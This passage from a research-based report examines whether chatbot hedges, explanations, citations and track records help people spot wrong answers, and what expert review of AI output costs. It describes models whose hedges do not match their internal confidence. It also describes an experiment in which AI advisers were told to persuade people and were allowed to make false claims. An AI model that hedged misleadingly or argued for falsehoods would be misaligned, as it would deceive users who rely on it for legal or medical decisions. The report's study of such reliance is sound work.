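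where $\text{dec}(A_n)$ is the decisiveness of claim $A_n$ and $\text{conf}(A_n)$ is the model's confidence in it. Suppose a chatbot flatly states that the tenant's landlord must give notice and that the period is 90 days, so both claims have a decisiveness of 1. All 20 new replies support the first claim, but only 12 support the second, which gives confidences of 1 and 0.6. The answer scores $1 - (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8$. If the chatbot had written "probably 90 days", and that wording had a decisiveness of 0.6, it would have scored a perfect 1.

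The 90-day figure would still be wrong. A model that makes the same mistake in all 21 replies and never hedges also gets a perfect score. Faithful hedges therefore protect readers only where the model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In the earlier tests of reasoning models, it was a worse guide on harder questions.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found that most hedged in ways that did not match their internal confidence. Telling the models to express uncertainty helped only a little. Some methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy made its wording reflect that confidence less well.

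A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, in which case readers could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated each model's average internal confidence across the sentences containing each hedge. They treated sentences without a hedge as one more category.

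Liu and Cohan found that a model's average confidence was similar across phrases such as "possibly" and "very likely". The averages should have been far apart if the model used the phrases to mean different things. Their standard deviation divided by their mean was only 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean confidence were 80%, the standard deviations would be about 13 and 6 percentage points.

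The meaning of a hedge also changed with the type of question. Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's average confidence for a hedge to predict its confidence in new sentences. The prediction was off by 0.11 on the same set of questions and by 0.26 on other sets. A tenant who has learned what "likely" means in a chatbot's answers about cooking therefore cannot assume that it means the same in an answer about eviction.

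Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader therefore has some reason to notice whether the chatbot hedged, but little reason to distinguish "likely" from "possibly".

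### Getting models to hedge more faithfully

MetaFaith is also the name of Liu and colleagues' method for improving hedges. They use a master prompt to have a language model write instructions that tell other models to assess how sure they are and express that in their answers. The method requires no retraining and works with any model that follows instructions. It improved faithfulness by 61% in the best case, and human judges preferred answers produced with the method to those produced without it in 83% of comparisons.

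Liu and Cohan tried this kind of instruction on four models and found that the average confidences for different hedges moved even closer together. The spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two results are compatible because MetaFaith's score depends on how decisive an answer sounds to people, whereas Liu and Cohan used each model's own pattern of hedging. An answer can sound suitably doubtful to people even if the model's hedges don't each correspond to a distinct level of doubt.

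A developer could also match the wording to the model's measured confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did in their estimates. Measuring confidence by asking every question 20 more times would be expensive, but developers can use token probabilities for short answers. The tenant can roughly check the model's confidence herself by asking the same question in several new chats. If one reply says 60 days and another says 90, she has a good reason to call an advocate, but agreement between the replies would be little evidence that they are correct.

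### A hundred answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and hedges 20. The table compares a case where it hedges eight of the wrong answers with a case where it hedges two of them.

| | Hedges catch 8 errors | Hedges catch 2 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Hedged answers that are right | 12 | 18 |
| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 2 | 8 |
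| Unhedged answers that are right | 78 | 72 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 2.5% | 10% |

A chatbot that hedged a fifth of its answers at random would flag a fifth of its errors on average, so hedges that flag two errors out of ten are no better than random. A chatbot whose hedges track its errors more closely can sound just as modest, and a reader who can't judge the answers can't tell which of the two she is using.

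The benefit also depends on the reader. The next table shows how many of the ten wrong answers three kinds of reader would accept. The first checks every hedged answer, catches any error in it, and accepts everything else. The second relies on 10% of hedged answers and 90% of unhedged ones, like the players in the trivia game. The third accepts 48% of hedged wrong answers and 56% of unhedged ones, like Kim's participants who saw first-person hedges.

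| Reader | Hedges catch 8 errors | Hedges catch 2 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every hedged answer | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Responds like the trivia players | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Responds like Kim's participants | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Better hedges prevent six mistakes for the first reader but only half a mistake for the third. Kim's participants saw random hedges, so they had no reason to learn to respond to them more strongly. The trivia players could look answers up for free. Most people who use a chatbot with good hedges would probably fall in between.

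Even good hedges lead to many unnecessary checks. To catch eight errors, the first reader has to check 20 answers, 12 of which are right. She should not reject the hedged answers without checking them, because each is still more likely to be right than wrong.

### Marking uncertainty inside the answer

A single hedge at the start of a long reply doesn't show which part is doubtful. The chatbot's confidence might be high that a tenant is entitled to notice but low on the length of the notice period, so marking the uncertainty of each part separately seems like an obvious improvement.

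In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested ways of showing a model's uncertainty with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and a second saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score, which the researchers call relation-level uncertainty. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

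| | No marking | Whole answer | By relation | Word by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Participant's answer was correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Word-by-word marking made people more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at choosing which ones to accept. They agreed with the AI 89% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, compared with 83% and 52% in the group that saw no marking.

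One possible reason is that the shading measures how predictable each word was, not whether the claim is true. A model may split its probability between "must" and "has to", which state the same rule, or give "90" a high probability when the number is wrong. Readers may also have taken the unshaded words as confirmed. Villavicencio and colleagues did not test either explanation, and some participants did find the shading useful for deciding what to check.

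The relation-level diagram reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no marking, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One said the tool already seemed to summarise the key information. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without going elsewhere. Some evidence supports this, since these participants searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. But their final answers were no more accurate, and they were less confident in them, so the diagram did not adequately replace checking.

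The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from the model's token probabilities, while the other scores came from prompting the model to rate its own confidence. A bar, a diagram and red shading also look very different. The experiment therefore compares three designs a company might realistically use, but it can't show that marking individual words would always raise agreement.

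### Hedges in other languages

People also interpret hedges differently depending on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to include phrases expressing confidence or doubt in their answers to exam questions. GPT-4o expressed strong doubt in 59% of its answers in Japanese, where hedges are common in ordinary speech, and in about 4% of its answers in English.

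This doesn't necessarily make the Japanese answers safer, because people fluent in both languages relied more on every type of phrase, including hedges, in Japanese than in English when they played a trivia game like Zhou's. They relied on 79% of the confident Japanese answers. Bilingual speakers of Japanese, French and German relied on an average of 66% of the confident English answers.

Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong, which was 15% in Japanese and 11% in English. This gives the chance that a person relies on a confident answer and is misled by it:

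$$\text{Japanese: } 0.789 \times 0.149 \approx 11.7\% \qquad \text{English: } 0.663 \times 0.113 \approx 7.5\%$$

The figures for German and French were between these two. These figures are rough estimates because they combine errors on exam questions with people's behaviour in a geography game. They also leave out mistakes in answers that were not confident. Most of the Japanese output consisted of such answers, so the total risk in Japanese could be higher or lower than calculated. But a developer who tested hedges only on English speakers could easily overestimate how well hedges protect speakers of other languages.

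### Needless doubt and habituation

Too many hedges can make people doubt correct answers, but people seem to recover from this more easily than from misplaced confidence. Zhou and colleagues ran longer versions of their trivia game, each with 25 people who played 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen correctly. When hedges always marked wrong answers and confident phrases always marked right ones, players chose correctly 97% of the time.

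In another version, the AI hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice 66% of the time in those rounds but 98% afterwards, when the hedges were accurate. In a third version, the AI was confident about five wrong answers. Players scored 76% in the early rounds and only 86% afterwards. They also began to rely on hedged answers slightly more often, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

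The researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so ordinary users may learn more slowly, especially as they rarely get such prompt feedback.

People may also stop paying attention to hedges if almost every reply has one. The warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is an extreme case. It applies equally to every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which ones to check.

None of these experiments followed people long enough to measure habituation directly, but there is evidence that people interpret a phrase in light of how the system usually talks. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had 50 people play with two AI agents, one that often sounded certain and one that often sounded unsure. Both also used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", and people relied on these about five percentage points more often when they came from the agent that usually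 sounded unsure.

A developer can't make a chatbot safer just by adding more hedges. If it hedges nearly everything, users may start to take "I'm pretty sure" as a guarantee. Hedging only the most doubtful answers would preserve the hedges' effect, but leave more errors unmarked.

### What hedging might cost a company

People may also prefer a system that sounds sure. In the *REL-A.I.* experiment, 74% of participants were willing to play again with the confident agent, but only 39.8% with the unsure one. They rated the confident agent's competence at 3.35 out of 5 and the unsure agent's at 2.45. They never saw either agent's answers, so they judged competence by tone alone.

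Kim's participants judged full answers, and their preference for answers without hedges was weaker. Their willingness to use the system averaged 3.25 out of 5 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges, a statistically significant drop. Their belief that the system was trustworthy did not change significantly. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal".

Both experiments measured only what people said they would do after one session, so neither shows that customers would leave. The hedges in Kim's experiment were also random, so users had good reason to find them unhelpful. People might value a system more if they discovered that its hedges saved them from mistakes. But in law or medicine they often can't discover this, so a company whose chatbot hedged accurately could lose users to a rival whose chatbot merely sounded more certain.

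Impersonal hedges did not reduce people's willingness to use the system, which averaged 3.36, but Kim and colleagues could not confirm that the hedges made people more accurate overall.

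## Using explanations, citations and track record

Even when a chatbot expresses no doubt, it usually gives reasons for its answer, and many chatbots now link to sources. Regular users can also recall how often its past answers turned out to be right. Reasons, sources and track record can all make an answer more convincing, but they work as checks only if they widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

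### Explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources on 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

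| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

People who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the values in any one row.

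Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI was wrong, 65% of those who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Looking for contradictions requires no knowledge of the subject, but participants still agreed with the AI 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when a wrong explanation was consistent. With only three such questions,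 part of this difference may come from the questions themselves. The check may also be becoming less useful, since the wrong arguments in Wen's experiment became more consistent after training.

### Reasons for and against an answer

Some kinds of explanation may work better than others. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had high-school graduates judge AI answers to eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Five groups of about 25 people saw different formats. One group saw the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Another saw a summary of that trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show. Two other groups saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards,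 giving reasons either for the answer or both for and against it.

| Format | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

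Palod and colleagues conclude that only reasons for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. The reasoning trace produced the same 21-point difference as those reasons, and the summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Even the one-sided argument did better than the answer alone.

People accepted the fewest errors when given reasons for and against, but the groups were small. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance.

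The best format also depends on how accurate the model is. If these rates held for a model that is right 95% of the time, readers would judge 67% of its answers correctly with reasons for and against, and 74% with the reasoning trace, because they would reject fewer right answers with the trace. Reasons for and against would still be better where acting on a wrong answer does far more harm than ignoring a right one.

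The participants most like the tenant were those who said they could not solve the problem. They judged 47% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 51% with an argument for it, 57% with reasons for and against it, and 59% with the reasoning trace. All four rates are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Reasons against an answer can also be too general to help, because a model can list possible mistakes for any answer. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer were mostly mistakes someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong.

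Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the reasoning trace in 57% of cases. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they did not find it helpful.

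### Citations as a cue

Citations can raise trust even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the replies. Each reply had zero, one or five numbered citations. The links either came from a Google search based on the reply or were drawn at random from other participants' questions.

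In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants trusted replies more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. To see a citation's web address, participants had to move the mouse over its number, which they did for fewer than 10% of the replies with citations. They had less trust in the replies they checked, perhaps because doubt had led them to check. The researchers did not measure whether the replies were correct, so the experiment does not show whether citations raise trust more for correct replies than for incorrect ones.

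People comparing AI search tools also seem to prefer answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 12,000 votes from a section of the Arena website for models that search the web, using the same kind of regression LMSYS had used for length and formatting. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, compared with 0.334 for length.

The researchers then had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. If these weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind of citation would win about 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer.

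Miroyan and colleagues note that these are correlations. Models that read more web pages also cite more, so their answers may be better for other reasons. But if voters had been checking the cited pages, irrelevant citations should have counted for much less than supporting ones.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations. They also tended to reject answers whose citations did not match the reference list. A reader can spot such a mismatch without knowing the field, but won't catch an invented source this way, like those in the court filings, if it appears in both the text and the reference list.

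### Opening the sources

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation undid most of that drop, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%.

People who opened a source seem to have gotten most of the benefit. Only 119 of the 308 participants ever opened one, and participants did so about a quarter of the times they could.

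| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 |
| Sources offered but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 18.7 |

People who opened a source took about twice as long as those who didn't, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. Participants chose whether to open sources, and those who did may be more careful in other ways, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Even the participants who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

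The sources were also unusually good for catching mistakes. The researchers took the explanations from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, and the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A page could therefore contradict a wrong answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the AI when this happened. But a chatbot that searches before it replies may get its mistake from the page it cites. If that page describes a rule that has since lapsed, a tenant who opens it will find the same mistake there.

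### Four experiments on track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether people learn from an adviser's record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. People get these questions right about half the time. Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers.

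On the first four questions, the AI adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The researchers told the advisers to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make false claims. In the groups with feedback, participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

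The table shows how many participants ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students, conversations | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: students, conversations | No | 38% | – | 48% |
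| 4: older adults, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: older adults, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been least sure about. With feedback, an adviser's record made a large difference to how persuasive it was. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

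The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. This made students harder to persuade, but the pattern was the same. Feedback cut the share of students persuaded by the never-right adviser from 48% to 21%. Without feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded 38%, which was not significantly different from the never-right adviser's 48%.

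About half of the 420 students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but when students got feedback, 25% followed hints that had always been right and 6% followed hints that had never been right. People therefore don't need to build a rapport with an adviser to learn how reliable it is.

In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants, and the AI was GPT-5. On the first question, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four correct answers, the AI's figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. People seem to trust an AI adviser from the start, so feedback mainly reduces their trust in a bad one.

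### A good record and a wrong answer

The 67% in the third experiment measures misplaced trust, because the adviser was wrong on the fifth question. Two-thirds of the participants who had learned that the adviser had been right before gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but never learned this. In the first experiment, participants agreed with the always-right adviser on 96% of the fifth questions where it argued for a wrong answer.

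A track record can help people tell reliable advisers from unreliable ones, which makes their trust better calibrated. It does not help them tell which of a reliable adviser's answers are wrong.

People were better at resisting false claims when they were confident in a correct answer of their own. When Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments, participants who had been 90% sure of their original answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer if it was true than if it was false. For those who had been 50% sure, the difference was about one point. But confidence is an unreliable defence, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

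Participants also failed to act on their own doubts. In the first experiment, they rated the never-right adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice. In the second, they correctly rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes than the other two, but they followed all three equally.

### Why expert advice rarely gives timely feedback

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why users seldom get the feedback that participants in their study received. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they rarely notice mistakes. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear, and they usually have several causes. Some questions never get a clear answer, which makes much expert advice a credence good.

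A user could get her own feedback by asking a chatbot questions that an expert has already answered for her, but she would need many of them. Suppose one chatbot is right 95% of the time and another 80%. The better one would get four questions in a row right 81% of the time and the worse one 41%, so four right answers favour the better chatbot by only about 2 to 1. Twenty right answers in a row would favour it by about 31 to 1, but few tenants have 20 questions about notice periods that an expert has already answered. The never-right advisers in the experiments were much easier to detect.

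### How far the puzzles and students carry over

The students were about 21 on average and attended one American university. The fourth experiment recruited adults with an average age of 37 and again found that an AI adviser's record mattered, but all of these adults received feedback. The finding that people don't adjust without feedback therefore comes only from students. Only 97 students in the third experiment had conversations without feedback, so a modest effect of the adviser's record could have gone unnoticed.

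The students also had little reason to try hard. They earned nothing for right answers, and in the first experiment the conversations lasted just over a minute on average. A tenant who could lose her home would probably ask more questions, and she could consult other sources, which the researchers did not let the students do.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Someone asking about an unfamiliar area of law probably has little confidence in any answer of her own, like the students in the second experiment, who followed the adviser about nine times out of ten. The adviser on the fifth question also always disagreed with the participant, which gave the participant a reason to think again that a tenant doesn't get from a chatbot that confirms what she already believes.

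The advisers' mistakes were deliberate too. A model arguing for an answer it could have recognised as wrong may be less convincing than one making an unintentional mistake, and the AI advisers in the first three experiments sometimes conceded the right answer. On the other hand, the researchers had told them to persuade, and ordinary chatbots are not given that instruction.

The participants got more trustworthy feedback than most users do, because the researchers supplied the right answers. A tenant, for example, is more likely to hear that her chatbot was wrong from her landlord, who has a stake in the answer.

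## What it costs to hire an expert reviewer

A tenant who has looked for hedges in the chatbot's reply and opened its sources may still not know whether 90 days is right. A tenancy lawyer could tell her, but someone has to pay for the lawyer's time. Prices for expert review can vary widely because the work varies. The lawyer might spend two minutes on the reply or two hours, depending on whether the client wants a score, a corrected letter or advice that the lawyer will take responsibility for.

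### The cost of one reviewed answer

The cost of having experts review one answer is roughly

$$C = n\,w\,h + d\,w_a h_a + \frac{F}{N} + L$$

- **Reviewing time** is $n\,w\,h$, where $n$ reviewers each spend $h$ hours at an hourly rate of $w$. The hours depend on the answer's length, but also on how much the reviewer has to look up and whether she must correct the mistakes she finds.
- **Adjudication** is $d\,w_a h_a$. When reviewers disagree, which happens for a share $d$ of answers, someone else spends $h_a$ hours deciding at a rate of $w_a$. Disagreement is common in professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of professional tasks, report that expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.
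- **Recruitment** costs $F$ in total, spread over $N$ answers. It includes finding experts, checking their credentials and training them.
- **Liability** is $L$, the cost per answer of insurance and expected claims. It is close to zero if the reviewer only gives a score, and can be substantial if she signs.

Suppose a company wants lawyers to check 200 chatbot answers about tenancy. Two lawyers each spend half an hour on every answer at $100 an hour, which costs $100 per answer. They disagree on 29% of the answers, and a senior lawyer charges $100 to settle each disagreement, which adds an average of $29 per answer. Recruitment costs $3,000, or $15 per answer. The total is $144 per answer, assuming no lawyer has to sign off on the answers. A single reviewer would cost $65 per answer, including recruitment, but the company wouldn't find out where a second lawyer would disagree.

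The tenant has only one answer to check, so she can't spread the cost of finding a lawyer over several. The lawyer also has to learn the facts of her situation, such as the length of her fixed term, before judging whether the answer fits them.

### What data companies pay experts

AI labs buy much of their expert review through data companies such as Mercor and Surge AI, which hire professionals as contractors to write test questions and grade models' answers. According to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, $60 to $150 for lawyers and $60 to $180 for finance experts. Mercor says its average rate is $111 an hour.

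Rates vary with the field and the task. Mercor's *Legal Expert* listing offers $70 to $90 an hour for writing legal test tasks to people with at least three years' experience. At the top end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. These are advertised rates, so they don't show how many hours anyone works at them. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 an hour for all AI trainers in the US, including those without professional qualifications.

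Experts' pay seems to be rising. Fortune (2026) reported an average of $86 on Mercor's website in January, and the later figure of $111 is 29% higher. But the average could also have risen because Mercor hired more doctors and fewer generalists, even if no individual earned more.

### What laboratories pay

The laboratory's bill also covers the data company's recruitment, management and profit. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor pays 60–70% of its gross revenue to contractors. A laboratory would then pay 1.4 to 1.7 times what the expert receives, or about $159 to $185 an hour at Mercor's average pay rate.

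Mercor's own figures give a similar result. According to Dagens PS, the company pays contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its annualised gross revenue passed $2 billion in June. Contractors therefore receive a little over 70% of revenue, although both figures are rounded and may not describe the same month.

The table applies Sacra's range to the advertised rates. It also includes median wages for May 2024 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), converted to hourly pay. The laboratory prices are estimates because Mercor probably takes a larger share on some projects than on others.

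| | Median US wage per hour | Data company pays | Laboratory pays (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | $73 | $60–150 | $86–250 |
| Doctors | At least $115 | $110–250 | $157–417 |
| Software engineers | $64 | Up to $120 | Up to $171–200 |

Data companies pay many professionals about as much as their ordinary jobs do, or more. A doctor quoted by Dagens PS says his hourly pay at Mercor matches his pay as a physician.

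### What clients pay

A practising professional's fee is higher than their wage because it also covers the office, support staff, insurance and unbilled hours. The courts of England and Wales publish guideline rates to help decide how much a losing party must pay towards the winner's legal costs. In 2025, the rate for a solicitor with more than eight years' experience ranged from £282 an hour in the cheapest areas to £566 for heavy commercial work in London. A client may have agreed to pay her own solicitor more.

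Lawyers at large American firms can cost even more. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) valued their time at $1,000 an hour, eight times the $125 it used for lawyers recruited through a data company. The $1,000 rate is the researchers' valuation, not an amount they were billed, so it gives only a rough idea of what a client would pay.

Wages are also a poor guide to what clients pay for doctors and engineers. The median American civil engineer earned about $48 an hour in 2024, but a client who wants one to review and stamp a design also pays for the firm's overheads and the risk it takes on. Doctors often charge by the visit, so their hourly price depends on how quickly they work.

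### Three thousand judgments for $48,500

JudgmentBench shows how cheap expert judgments can be when nobody has to rely on them. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer to each of 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in a motion. Fifty-one lawyers then either scored the answers against a rubric (a list of points that earn or lose marks) or picked the better of two answers.

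The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours. Yang and colleagues value this time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment. They spent less than that because 11 of the lawyers worked for free through their firms' pro bono programmes. The other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company.

The average combines two groups with very different hourly rates. For the total to come to $48,500, the lawyers from the large firms must have contributed about 21 hours and the others about 221, so the first group accounts for 9% of the time but 43% of the value. The average judgment would have cost about $10 if all the time had cost $125 an hour, and about $80 at $1,000 an hour. The higher rate applies to everyone from the large firms, whatever their seniority, and only six of the 51 lawyers were partners.

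| Type of judgment | Median time | Cost at $125 an hour | Cost at $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 4.73 minutes | $9.85 | $79 |
| Comparison of two answers | 1.92 minutes | $4.00 | $32 |

Of the terms in the formula, the $48,500 covers only reviewing time. It leaves out recruitment, the website the lawyers used and the work of a lawyer with over 30 years' experience who helped the researchers set the quality levels. It also leaves out the tasks and rubrics, which the legal AI company Harvey supplied. Nobody adjudicated disagreements or took on liability for the answers.

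The cheaper method, a two-minute comparison, also ranked the answers better. Lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better in 67% of comparisons, while rubric scores put the two answers in the intended order only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. But the answer meant to be better was almost always the longer one. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the weaker answers with new ones longer than the excellent answers, and the lawyers' preference for the excellent answers fell from 70% to 44%. The comparisons may therefore partly measure length, although the rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers.

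### Why a score costs less than advice

One of the slowest tasks to judge was answering the arguments in a summary judgment brief, which asks a court to decide a case without a trial. Lawyers took a median of 21.6 minutes to make all three judgments, or about seven minutes each. A lawyer who had to file one of those answers would need much longer to check it, because she would have to read the brief and the evidence, look up the cited cases, and consider arguments the answer had left out.

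The graders had less to work out because an expert had already listed in the rubric the points a good answer should contain. The lawyers could look for them one by one, as Ross did with the five points in the tenancy test. A new client's problem doesn't come with such a list. Writing one means working out most of the answer, and the list can be used only once unless someone else has the same problem.

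A lawyer who scores an answer also doesn't have to fix it. She can mark it down for citing an invented case, but a client would need her to find a real one or change the argument. Comparing two answers takes even less work, since she only has to say which is better, even if both are wrong.

At $1,000 an hour, a lawyer who needed two hours to check and correct the answer properly would charge $2,000, about 25 times the cost of a median rubric score at the same rate. The lawyer may still decline to sign the result without also charging for the risk.

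### Reviewing AI work compared with doing it from scratch

Expert review saves money only if it costs less than having an expert do the work. GDPval compares the two costs on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts. Experienced professionals completed each task, and other experts compared their work with the AI's without being told which was which.

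Doing a task from scratch took an average of 404 minutes and cost $361. Reviewing the AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86, or 27% of the time and 24% of the cost.

Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert reviews the AI's draft, uses it if it is better than her own would have been, and otherwise does the whole task herself. If $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time to do the task from scratch and $p$ the share of drafts she can use, the expected time is

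$$T = M + R + (1-p)H$$

This is shorter than $H$ only if $p$ is greater than $(M+R)/H$. Since the model takes only a few minutes, review eliminates all the time savings if fewer than about 27% of drafts are usable. The threshold for cost is about 24%.

The results for four OpenAI models fit this. Figures above 1 mean the expert finished faster or more cheaply with the AI than without it.

| Model | Usable drafts | Speed, one attempt | Cost saving, one attempt | Speed, repeated attempts |
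|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.90× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.13× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.18× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was below the threshold, so it made the expert slower, and o4-mini was barely above it. In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. With GPT-4o, this more than doubled the time because she had to review every failed draft. Without review, GPT-5 would have been 90 times as fast as the expert.

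### When the threshold moves

These thresholds depend on how many people review the work and what they charge. Two reviewers would take 218 minutes in total, which raises the time threshold to 54%. Three would raise it to 81%, and four would take longer than doing the task from scratch, so even perfect drafts would save no expert time. If a single reviewer charges twice as much as the person who would otherwise do the work, the cost threshold doubles to about 48%.

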